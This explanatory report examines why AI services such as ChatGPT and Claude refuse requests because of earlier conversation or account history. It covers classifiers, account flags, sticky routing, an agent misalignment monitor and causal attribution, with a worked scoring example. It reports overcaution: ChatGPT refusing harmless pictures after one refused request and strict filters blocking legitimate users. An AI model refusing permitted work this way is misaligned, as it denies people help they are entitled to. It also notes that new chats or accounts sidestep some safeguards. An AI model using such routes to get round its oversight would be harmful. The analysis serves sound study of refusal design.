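# Explaining AI refusals that depend on conversation or account history

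## Refusals that depend on more than the current message

When a chatbot or other AI service refuses a request for safety reasons, the decision can depend on earlier events as well as the latest message. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT received the same request, for a picture of a coffee cup on a wooden table, in 40 conversations. ChatGPT drew the cup in all 10 conversations that contained only harmless requests, but refused in all 30 that had begun with a request to remove the watermark from a copyrighted photograph. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but one person ran the test by hand, on one model, on one day in November 2025, so other services may behave differently.

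ChatGPT's refusal to draw the cup is a history-dependent refusal, meaning that the service would not have refused the same current input without the earlier record. The term applies whether or not the earlier message was harmful or anyone designed the service to behave this way.

### What counts as a refusal

In this report, a refusal is any safety decision that withholds or limits a response. The service may decline in words, block the request before any answer appears, stop an answer midway, or switch to a weaker model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals by language models, separates explicit non-compliance, where a phrase in the reply negates the requested action, from implicit non-compliance, which the reader may have to infer. A delay while an extra check runs is not yet a refusal, because the full answer may still arrive. A network failure is not a refusal either,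 though the user may not be able to tell the difference.

Comparing two conversations proves little if each was run only once, because AI services do not always respond the same way to the same prompt. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports refusals of several harmless creative prompts, including one for a map of an escape from a mental hospital. Some refused prompts were accepted when the testers simply tried again, while others needed an added statement that the content was fictitious. Someone who had opened a new conversation before retrying could easily have blamed the old conversation for a refusal that happened by chance.

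An earlier message can also matter without being suspicious. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) put the same questions to nine models from three companies, either as the opening message or after one harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the factual question first lowered every model's answer rate, by 17.8 percentage points overall. The test was limited to questions asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. Jordan also counted partial answers and requests for clarification as failures to answer, so the drop is not purely a rise in refusals. Even so, the result shows that a refusal can depend on conversation history when nobody has done anything wrong and no safety system has flagged anything.

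### Who refuses, and on the basis of what

Three parts of a service can produce a refusal. One is the language model that writes the replies. It processes the whole transcript again at every turn, so earlier messages can influence it even if the service hasn't stored a separate warning about them.

Another is a classifier, a model that scores or labels text for risk and is separate from the model that answers. A classifier can check a request before the answer begins, or monitor the answer as it appears and cut it off. *Handle streaming refusals*, a technical guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how software developers can see the difference. A refusal by the model appears as ordinary text, while a classifier's intervention ends the response with a special code. Input that fails a validation check produces an error.

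The last is an account rule, a condition that ordinary software applies to stored records. For example, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a rule under which a customer whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk receives a warning and then loses access to the model. Classifiers produce the scores, but once the rule takes effect, the content of the current message no longer matters.

A system's safety state is the information it keeps from the past and reads when deciding whether to refuse. This may be a full transcript, a summary, a flag, a count or a score. The scope of a safety state is how far it reaches, and there are four scopes.

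| Scope | What the service may keep | Effect of opening a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The transcript, or a flag attached to it | Leaves the safety state behind |
| Several conversations | A summary or saved memory of earlier chats | None if the service reads the summary or memory again |
| An account | A count of flagged requests, or a temporary restriction | None; the restriction stays until it expires or someone lifts it |
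| A whole organisation | Flagged activity from all of its users | None, and users who sent nothing suspicious can lose access too |

The coffee cup comparison works because the safety state in that case applied only to the one conversation. If an account restriction were responsible, the model would refuse in both the old and the new conversation, and a user who compared them would wrongly conclude that history had played no part. The comparison would need a second account with a clean record.

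It can also be hard to tell where the current input ends and history begins. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A memory saved last month is part of the history even though it reaches the model together with today's message, while a web page the model fetches to answer that message is part of the current input.

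Restrictions on a whole organisation cause a different problem. In the Microsoft forum thread *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, a developer who had lost an entire service guessed that medical students' study material might be involved. The developer had expected the provider to deny only the offending request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a partial remedy. If a business labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may withdraw access from one user when the whole organisation could otherwise lose it.

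### Why providers look back

Some refusals depend on more than the current message, mainly because the same words can mean different things. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, gives two examples about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should answer a user who only asks for the bomb's volume, but refuse one who asks for help building it and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. The second user states the intention and asks the question in the same message. In a real conversation, the user may state the intention first and ask the question later, so the latest message is only a geometry question. A service that looked at that message alone would have to treat both users alike.

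Under the *Model Spec*, if a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the model should typically assume the best and help. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so most of its evidence is what the user has already written. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* does not mention this rule.

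Withholding the volume of the sphere from the would-be bomb builder prevents very little, since any calculator will give the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres. OpenAI's stated reason for the rule is that helping someone who has declared an illicit purpose would amount to endorsing it. In other cases, the aim is to protect the user. When a user writes that they have lost their job and cannot pay the rent, and then asks where to buy a rope, the *Model Spec* calls for concern and a pointer to professional help, and treats naming a hardware store as a violation. An explanation suited to the would-be bomb builder would be wrong for this user, although in both cases the model withholds an ordinary fact because of the context.

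OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends the same reasoning to separate conversations. A request that looks ordinary on its own may be concerning when an earlier chat showed signs of distress or harmful intent. For rare, serious cases, OpenAI keeps short notes of such signs for a limited time. People can also split a harmful task into several requests that each look harmless.

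There is some evidence that taking history into account works. In OpenAI's internal tests on long conversations, its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the underlying rates, so it is hard to judge how large these gains are in practice, and the test conversations imitated high-risk situations. For everyday chats, OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about the average conversation, but it does not rule out mistaken refusals for a small number of people, who are the ones who will want an explanation.

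### What engineers, users and regulators need

A history-citing explanation gives earlier events or accumulated state as a reason for the refusal. OpenAI has used notices of this type, such as "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". This notice refers to a running total but doesn't identify any of the events counted, so an explanation can cite history and still be vague. Anthropic's sample wording, that a request "could enable cyber harm", gives a category but no history, and which of the two notices is better depends on the reader.

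To debug a refusal, engineers need to know its cause and be able to reproduce it. In the forum thread *Unable to Reach the Modle provider*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reported a connection problem. Someone replying for Cursor looked up the request ID and found that the connection was fine. The model's provider had temporarily limited the account over possibly suspicious cybersecurity activity, and Cursor had displayed this as a generic failure to reach the provider. Engineers who monitor only error rates can also miss refusals entirely, because Anthropic's classifier refusals arrive as successful responses. Even an engineer who knows the cause may get a normal answer when resending the request from a clean test account, because that account lacks the safety state that produced the refusal.

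The most useful thing to tell users about a refusal is probably its scope, because that determines what they can do next and how they can object. If the problem is confined to one conversation, they can start a new one. If their account is restricted, they can wait or appeal, and if the block covers their whole organisation, they can contact whoever runs its account. In DeVilling's test, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a different prompt when only a new chat would work, which wastes the user's time and gives the impression that pictures of coffee cups are forbidden. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that repeating a refusal word for word leads to a dead end, where the user escalates or gives up.

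People also need information to contest a refusal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who report a mistaken block for the exact message they received, the model, the time and, if they have it, the request ID. The Cursor user had an exact message, but it described the wrong problem.

A regulator cares less about a single case than about whether the provider applied its stated rules to everyone. Published rules don't prove this. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, notes that significant gaps remain despite the developers' promises. Its example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. That example concerns flattery, not refusals, but in both cases an outsider who has only the published text cannot tell which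 decisions followed it. Rules also change, as the *Model Spec* did in August 2026, so a regulator needs to know which version was in force when the service refused.

### Four questions that people confuse

Complaints about refusals tend to run several issues together. It helps to ask separately:

- Was the refusal correct?
- Did the reason given in the explanation actually cause it?
- Did the service record the decision faithfully?
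- Can the person challenge it and have it changed?

Whether a refusal is correct depends on how much of the record a reviewer may consider. If a user states a plan to build a bomb and then asks for the volume of a sphere, refusing follows OpenAI's rule, but it looks absurd to a reviewer who sees only the last message. A justified refusal does not justify later ones, though. ChatGPT was wrong to decline the coffee cup request even though it had been right to decline to remove the watermark.

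An explanation can be right or wrong about the cause of a refusal whether or not the refusal itself was correct. In 13 of DeVilling's 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed its refusals of harmless pictures to the earlier requests. The comparison with the other 10 conversations supports that explanation. ChatGPT's own statement is weak evidence, because a model can write such a sentence from the transcript without any access to the filter that blocked the pictures. Without the comparison, nobody could have known whether the explanation was accurate or just a plausible guess.

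A service can keep accurate records of a refusal while showing the user a misleading message, as in the Cursor case, where the records behind the request number were good enough to find the flag. A refusal can also be recorded accurately but based on false information. OpenAI's evaluations gave its notes on earlier conversations an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so some of them presumably contain errors. If a refusal relied on one of those notes, the log could accurately show that the service read the note and acted on it, even though the note was wrong.

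Good answers to the other questions do not guarantee contestability, which is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company cannot currently unblock an individual end user's identifier. A person could have a clear explanation, a complete record and proof of a mistake, and their identifier would still stay blocked. The user with the coffee cup is in a better position because starting a new conversation produces the picture, but this is only a workaround. Nobody has reviewed the refusal, and the next user will get it too. The equivalent workaround for someone whose account or identifier is blocked would be to open another account, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

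## How AI services carry safety decisions forward

Starting a new chat ends the coffee cup refusal but does not unblock an identifier, because the safety state behind the two refusals is stored in different places. Predicting how long a history-dependent refusal will last requires knowing what the service stores, what reads it, what happens as a result and how the effect ends. OpenAI and Anthropic describe much of this for their own services, but their documentation tends to omit the scores or counts that trigger a restriction.

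### Within one conversation

The simplest way for earlier messages to affect later safety decisions is through the transcript. Developers connect their software to Anthropic's models through an API, and that software resends the earlier messages with each new request. The classifiers for Fable models check those messages each time, so an old message can keep causing refusals.

This is why Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a classifier refusal. They can remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history entirely. Otherwise, the refusals continue. The guide mentions no waiting period. Developers can also retry the refused request on another Claude model, which can usually answer it.

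The Claude apps carry forward the choice of model as well as the text. When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model, the app normally reruns the request on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic notes that the app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. For example, a user might ask about a software exploit, which triggers the switch, and then ask for help with a cover letter. Opus writes the letter, even if the Fable classifiers would not have blocked that request. The user can switch back manually, but the same check may send the conversation to Opus again while the original request is still in it.

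A refusal can also affect later requests in the API. Developers can arrange for a refused request to go automatically to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model without running the one the developer asked for. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves customers from paying on every turn for an attempt that would predictably fail. No model refuses on those later turns, so someone who inspected only the latest exchange would see a weaker model answering and no refusal to explain it.

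For sticky routing, the API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash of the conversation so far. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and the same text always gives the same string, so the API can recognise a conversation without storing its contents. If a developer edits an early message, the hash should no longer match and the sticky routing should end, though Anthropic does not say this explicitly. Anthropic warns that the API may try the original model again at any time, so two identical requests sent a few minutes apart can reach different models.

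Editing the history has become harder, however. Developers send the model's earlier reasoning back with the messages, in encrypted "thinking blocks". Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if anything before such a block has changed. The rule covers every API account on Fable 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other recent models. Developers can still rephrase the newest message, because no thinking block comes after it. To rephrase the third message of twenty, they must let the API drop the affected blocks, and the model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic made the change to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models. As a side effect, the oldest messages are now the most awkward to remove, and they may well be the ones causing a history-dependent refusal.

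Some safety checks monitor a model's internal computations rather than the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which do this while the model writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway. These computations depend on the whole conversation, so an earlier message can affect whether an answer is stopped without anything in the system marking that message as the cause.

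A conversation can also end because of what the AI did. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after they occur, checking whether it interpreted the user's instructions properly when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. Once the monitor stops a conversation, the API rejects any attempt to continue, and there is no general way to resume. OpenAI says a flag does not establish that the user violated a policy.

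The service has to recognise a request as a continuation before it can block it. OpenAI can do this only if the developer uses one of three features that tie requests together: saved reasoning, a connection that stays open between requests, or OpenAI's tool for condensing long histories. For other requests through the same interface, the monitor can send an alert but does not stop the conversation automatically. Whether the same agent behaviour ends a conversation could therefore depend solely on how the developer built their software.

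Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, sometimes have more control. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a pause during which the user can read the findings and, if the option is available, let the agent continue. In other cases, such as on mobile, OpenAI gives no detailed explanation and the chat cannot resume.

### Across several conversations

A new chat starts without the transcripts of earlier ones, so a service can take an earlier warning sign into account only if it has stored a record of it. ChatGPT keeps notes, called safety summaries, on earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them separate from ordinary personalisation and long-term memory. Mental health experts advised the company on when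 to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI does not say how many days it keeps the summaries.

ChatGPT uses a summary as extra context and may calm the conversation down, leave out details or suggest something safer. A summary does not trigger a refusal by itself. The same summary could contribute to a refusal in one chat and make no difference in another, so its effect is harder to predict than a fixed rule's.

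OpenAI reported these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row relates directly to memory between conversations. The gains within one long conversation probably come from the other part of the update, in which OpenAI changed its policies and training to help the model detect warning signs as they build up. It isn't clear why self-harm cases improved more in one setting while cases of harm to others improved more in the other. This reversal may mean very little without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20 safe responses in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 90.

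These internal evaluations measure whether ChatGPT became more careful when it should have, but not how often a summary made it too careful with someone who was never at risk. The finding that users had no overall preference in everyday chats is too coarse to show how often that happened.

The quality scores for the summaries leave a similar gap, because an average doesn't show how serious the errors were. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries contained a small slip and scored 4, while the rest were perfect. If the lowest possible score was 1, it could also mean that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect, which would be much worse for the people concerned.

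So far OpenAI has limited this work to self-harm and harm to others. It may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Those areas have many legitimate professional users, so mistaken refusals could do considerably more harm there.

Because Anthropic's checks cover saved memory, a memory that Claude saved for convenience can affect later safety decisions, even without a special note. If Claude has remembered that a user analyses malware for a living, the classifier's input includes that fact when the user asks about something else. Deleting the memory would presumably remove the effect, but the user would first have to suspect that the memory was having one.

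Short notes are of limited use against someone who splits a harmful project into many harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding the data is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. Under the arrangement for business customers it announced in September 2026, automated systems look for signs of serious misuse in a rolling window of recent traffic, where older data drops out as new data comes in. They also look for stolen credentials.

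What they find goes to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do about it. A pattern in the stored history may therefore lead to no refusal, or to an employer restricting an employee. That employee would have little to gain from asking Anthropic for an explanation, because the employer made the decision.

### Across an account or an organisation

If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI first warns it with an error and an email. The organisation loses access to GPT-5 only if such requests continue past a time limit, which OpenAI says is usually seven days. To apply this rule, OpenAI must keep at least a count of high-risk results and the date of the warning. In its description of the rule, OpenAI does not define "repeatedly" or explain how an organisation gets its access back.

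OpenAI's cybersecurity rule also involves a seven-day period. When suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, the company may temporarily revoke access to its models with advanced cyber capabilities, and it invites customers to contact support if they need access "before the 7-day period ends". Seven days appears to be how long the loss of access lasts under this rule, whereas under the GPT-5 rule it is roughly how long a customer has to fix the problem before losing access. A customer who confused the two might wait for access to return when it was not going to, or think there was still time when the block had already started.

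Both rules can affect everyone in an organisation, but developers can narrow them with safety identifiers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing a username or email address to create each identifier, so that OpenAI can recognise the same person again without learning who they are. For visitors who have not logged in, a developer can send a session ID, which limits the recognisable history to that session. Identifiers do not carry over automatically between APIs or sessions, so a developer who forgets to send the same value each time will split one person's record in two.

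OpenAI can respond in steps once an identifier is in place. It may first delay a user's answers while it runs additional checks, and stop the request if a check fails. After a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier, so every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. In cybersecurity cases, it may revoke one user's access after human review and warnings. OpenAI also blocks some individual requests from customers with zero data retention, whose request content it does not keep.

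In June 2026, OpenAI described a broader measure for two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If an account had recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flagged as potentially risky, additional checks could run on every request from that account, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply the measure across Codex and ChatGPT, so a week of security work in Codex could slow down answers to recipe questions in ChatGPT. The additional checks were temporary but had no fixed end date, and new risky activity could extend them.

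In that design, account history only decided whether a request went through an additional check, which then had to find something wrong with the response. Most answers to recipe questions would presumably have arrived late but complete. But any classifier can raise false alarms, and an account that is checked on every request is more likely to run into one than an account that is rarely checked. OpenAI was also being deliberately strict at the time. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the cyber safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it acknowledges that they cause friction for harmless users.

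Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* explains that detection models flag potentially harmful content and that safety filters may then block the response. For users who repeatedly violate its policies, Anthropic may temporarily apply enhanced safety filters, which make the detection models more sensitive. A borderline request might therefore fail for one user and succeed for another, while a plainly harmless one should succeed for both. Anthropic removes the enhanced filters after a period of no or few violations, so a single further flag need not keep a user under them.

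Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on ongoing thresholds of violations across the entire account. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing.

Account history can also work in a user's favour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is trying to block fewer legitimate requests, partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". It doesn't list the signals, but if a long, clean record is one of them, a new account might get refusals that an established account avoids. Sending the same request from a new account would then be a less reliable test for an account restriction. Even if both accounts got refusals, history could still be the cause, because the old account might be refused for its flags and the new one for its lack of a record.

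The most serious account measures end a user's access to the service. OpenAI lists warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closure, and says that continued violations after a warning can lead to closure. It does not promise that every user will go through these stages in order. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who look at flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. If they find a violation that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The restriction then applies to the person, so changing accounts is no longer a reliable way to test for it or get around it.

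### Which rules still apply

Several of these measures have changed within months. OpenAI's documentation still included its rule on repeated high-risk requests in late November 2026. The sample code on the same page mentions a GPT-6.1 model, so OpenAI has evidently updated the page and left the rule in place. But the rule refers only to GPT-5, and it is uncertain whether it covers the newer models. The cybersecurity rule is more clearly up to date, since it names GPT-6 Cyber.

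By late July, OpenAI had rewritten its help page. The new version described additional checks on some requests but no longer mentioned the June account-level checks, which covered everything an account sends. OpenAI may have dropped those checks or only stopped describing them.

Account history continued to matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the GPT-6 Astra model, says that OpenAI trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. The stricter behaviour covers a broader range of dual-use topics, those with both legitimate and harmful applications. The overview does not explain how a user acquires or loses this flag.

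An account flag can now affect the model that writes the answer. If that model declines in ordinary words, the reply may look like a judgement about the current question. An engineer who sees no classifier code or account error could easily conclude that history played no part in the refusal.

Anthropic's help centre still listed enhanced safety filters in July 2026. Anthropic says it "may" apply them, but not how often. The account trust signals appear in a newer article that also covers Opus 5.5, so Anthropic's use of account history seems to be growing.

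### A worked example: a score that builds up

None of these providers publishes a formula, but a simple one shows how several acceptable requests can add up to a refusal. It is an illustration only, and no provider is known to use it. Suppose that a classifier gives each request a risk score, looking at that request alone. The service also keeps a running total for the account, which it updates as follows:

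S_t = 0.8 × S_(t−1) + r_t

Here r_t is the risk score of request number t, and S_t is the total after that request. The total starts at zero. With each new request, the service keeps 80% of the old total and adds the new score. It refuses whenever the total is at least 1.

The first three requests score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The total goes from 0.5 to 0.8 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4) and then to 0.94 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3), so the service answers all three. The fourth request scores 0.6, which brings the total to 1.352 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.6), so the service refuses it. This is a history-dependent refusal, because on a new account the same request would have had a total of only 0.6 and would have passed.

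The user then asks something harmless, with a score of 0. The total falls only to 1.08, so the service refuses again. A sixth request, also harmless, brings the total down to 0.87, and the service answers. This looks arbitrary to the user, because the service refused one harmless question and answered the next.

The formula also works as a moving limit on the current request. The service refuses when r_t is at least 1 − 0.8 × S_(t−1). A new account can send anything that scores below 1. By the fourth request the limit has dropped to 0.248, so the service would refuse even a repeat of the third request, which scored 0.3. At the fifth request the limit is below zero, so the service refuses everything. Enhanced filters like Anthropic's probably act more like a limit that drops but stays above zero, since users under them can still get answers to harmless questions.

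Old requests count less and less toward the total but never drop out completely. Each one loses about half its weight after three more requests. If every request a user makes scores 0.2, the total approaches 1 without reaching it, and the service never refuses. If every request scores 0.21, the service refuses the fourteenth. Two users with almost identical habits can therefore get very different results, and no single request stands out as the cause of the second user's refusal.

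If the rule instead counted only high-risk requests, with "high" starting at 0.7, none of the first four requests would count and the service would answer them all. This kind of rule is easier to explain because each counted request is serious enough to cite. It is also easier to evade, since someone can stay just below the threshold indefinitely.

Two further design choices have large effects. One is whether a refused request adds to the total, as it does in this example. If the service had refused the fourth request but left its 0.6 out of the stored total, the total at the fifth request would have been only 0.60, and that request would have passed. Counting refused requests makes sense against someone probing for a way through, but it penalises a confused user who tries again.

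The other choice is whether the total fades with each request or with time. Here it fades with each request, so a user's score stays the same during a month away but falls within minutes if they send a few harmless questions. Such a score would be a poor defence against anyone who knew the formula. The periods OpenAI and Anthropic mention are lengths of time, such as seven days, or depend on recent activity.

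A running total is also only one way to end a restriction. With a permanent flag, the service marks the account the first time the total reaches 1 and refuses everything afterwards. OpenAI's blocks on individual identifiers come close to this. Another option is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving a restricted state. Suppose that the restriction begins when the total reaches 1 and ends only when it falls below 0.5. If every request after the fourth is harmless, the three designs give these results:

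| Request | Risk score | Total | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Permanent flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.94 | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.35 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 5 | 0 | 1.08 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 6 | 0 | 0.87 | Answered | Refused | Refused |
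| 7 | 0 | 0.69 | Answered | Refused | Refused |
| 8 | 0 | 0.55 | Answered | Refused | Refused |
| 9 | 0 | 0.44 | Answered | Answered | Refused |

Separate thresholds prevent an account from repeatedly moving in and out of a restriction. With one threshold, a seventh request that scored 0.4 would push the total back up to 1.09 and cause another refusal, right after the sixth request had passed. With separate thresholds, the user stays restricted until the total has clearly fallen. In this example, that leads to three extra refusals of harmless requests.

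With separate thresholds, the total alone also no longer determines the outcome. The service answers the second request at 0.80 but refuses the seventh at 0.69, because by then the account is in the restricted state. Someone who saw only the scores would think the service had made a mistake.

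## Finding which earlier event caused a refusal

When the service in the worked example refuses the fourth request, the user will probably ask which of the earlier three caused the refusal, and an engineer will want to know which one to remove. Both questions assume a single answer. The standard way to look for it is to remove one earlier event and check whether the refusal disappears. This is called the but-for test, a name that comes from the law, where an act counts as the cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

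### Why the but-for test can fail

The four requests scored 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and the service refuses when the total is at least 1. Because the service keeps only 80% of the old total each time, the first request contributes just 0.256 by the time of the fourth (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The second also contributes 0.256, and the third 0.24. Replacing an earlier request with a harmless one takes its contribution out of the total:

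| Earlier requests replaced | Total at the fourth request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.352 | Refused |
| First | 1.096 | Refused |
| Second | 1.096 | Refused |
| Third | 1.112 | Refused |
| First and second | 0.840 | Answered |
| First and third | 0.856 | Answered |
| Second and third | 0.856 | Answered |

Removing any one of the three earlier requests leaves the refusal in place, so none of them passes the but-for test. The history still matters, because the service would answer the same request on a new account. A notice that named the second request as the reason would mislead the user into thinking the service would have answered without it. It would be accurate to tell the user that any two of the three earlier requests were enough to cause the refusal.

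Only the fourth request passes the test. If the user had sent something harmless instead, the total would have been 0.752. An engineer who tested all four requests separately would therefore conclude that the current request was the only cause, and might file the case as an ordinary refusal unrelated to history.

The result can also depend on how a request is removed. In the table, a harmless request replaces each removed one, so the others fade as much as before. Deleting a request makes the earlier ones fade less. If an engineer deletes the second and third requests, the total is exactly 1 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6), and the service still refuses. Either method is acceptable, but the finding that removing any two requests lifts the refusal holds only when they are replaced.

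Later messages in a conversation often respond to earlier ones, so a user who had never sent the second request might not have sent the third. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains more generally that changing an early step in a sequence of decisions changes the conditions for the next one. The but-for test keeps the rest of the conversation as it was, so it can show how the service would have treated the edited conversation, but not what would have happened to the user.

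Testers also need to run each version many times and compare refusal rates. If a service refused a borderline request half the time regardless of history, testers who ran it once with the earlier event and once without it would wrongly blame that event in a quarter of cases.

### When several events are jointly responsible

Philosophers call a case overdetermined when an outcome has more causes than it needed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines it as one where a theory of causation recognises something as a cause even though it fails the but-for test. The usual example is a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist, either of which would have been enough. In the worked example, no single earlier request is enough to cause the refusal, but three together are more than enough.

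One solution is to find the minimal sets, the smallest groups of events whose removal lifts the refusal. Here there are three such sets, each a pair of earlier requests. They are probably the most useful answer for an engineer because they show the possible fixes. Finding them takes a lot of computation, though. Three earlier events can be kept or removed in 8 combinations, and twenty events in more than a million.

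A shortcut is to remove the events one at a time, putting back any that the refusal depends on. The first request stays out, because the total is still 1.096 without it. The second goes back in, because the total drops to 0.84 without it, and so does the third, for the same reason. After only three tests, the engineer knows that the second and third requests, combined with the fourth, were enough to cause the refusal. However, the shortcut finds only one sufficient explanation and doesn't show whether there are others. If the engineer had started by removing the third request, the test would have ended with the first and second instead.

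The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general account, in which an event can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under slightly different circumstances. If the second request had been harmless, removing the first would have lowered the total from 1.096 to 0.84 and prevented the refusal, so the first request counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two requests.

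Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter version that lets us hold other facts as they actually were, but not change them to something that never happened. Under this version, no single earlier request is a cause, but each pair is. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats an event as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set that is enough for the outcome, which makes all three requests causes again. Because these definitions give different answers for the same facts, an engineer who reports that the second request was "a cause" of the refusal has to say which definition they used.

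Halpern's version is more helpful with preemption, where one event produces an outcome that another would have produced anyway. In his example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Similarly, suppose the fourth request sets a permanent flag, the fifth also scores 0.6, and the service then refuses a harmless sixth. Without the fourth request, the fifth would have brought the total to 1.20 and set the flag itself, so the fourth fails the but-for test. Halpern's definition lets the engineer hold fixed the fact that the fifth request did not set the flag. Then removing the fourth request leaves no flag, and the service answers the sixth. The fourth request therefore counts as a cause of the refusal, which matches common sense, but showing this requires knowing how the flag works and when the service set it.

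Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide responsibility for a refusal among the earlier events. The method adds these events one at a time, in every possible order, and in each order credits the event that makes the service refuse. In the worked example, that is always the second request added. Each of the three requests is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third of the responsibility.

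The shares always add up to the whole, and no event has to be singled out. But they hide how the events combine, as a comparison of three possible rules shows:

| Earlier events needed for a refusal | Does removing one lift it? | Smallest removal that lifts it | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | Any one | One third |
| Any two, as in the worked example | No | Any two | One third |
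| Any one | No | All three | One third |

An engineer who saw only that each event had a one-third share would not know whether to remove one event or all of them. The shares also depend on which events are included. If the current request is also included, it gets one half and each earlier request gets one sixth.

### A but-for test from outside

People outside a company usually cannot edit its records, but they can compare conversations that contain an earlier event with conversations that don't. DeVilling did this with ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1. Each of the 30 test conversations opened with a watermarked photograph from a property listing and a request to remove the text. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked it to create a clean version of the room without copying the image. ChatGPT refused that too, although in earlier trials it had sometimes suggested doing so.

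DeVilling then asked for four harmless pictures (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and the coffee cup), followed by a short program to calculate mortgage payments. The 10 control conversations contained only these five requests. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 picture requests in the test conversations and none of the 40 in the controls. It wrote the program every time.

ChatGPT refused at least three of the four picture requests in every test conversation and none in any control conversation. Requests in the same conversation are not independent evidence, but the result still holds if each conversation counts as one observation.

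The comparison shows that the opening as a whole made the difference, but not which part of it did, because the opening contained an uploaded photograph, two requests and two refusals, and the controls had none of these. A conversation that began with a harmless photograph would test whether the upload alone was enough. One that began with a harmless question would test whether any earlier exchange mattered, which is plausible given how much a single factual question lowered answer rates in Jordan's experiment.

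DeVilling found no sign that the effect wore off within ten minutes. ChatGPT refused between 96% and 98% of picture requests whether they came less than two minutes after the opening, two to five minutes after it, or later. The refusals also continued after temporary usage limits cleared, when ChatGPT refused 47 of the 48 pictures requested.

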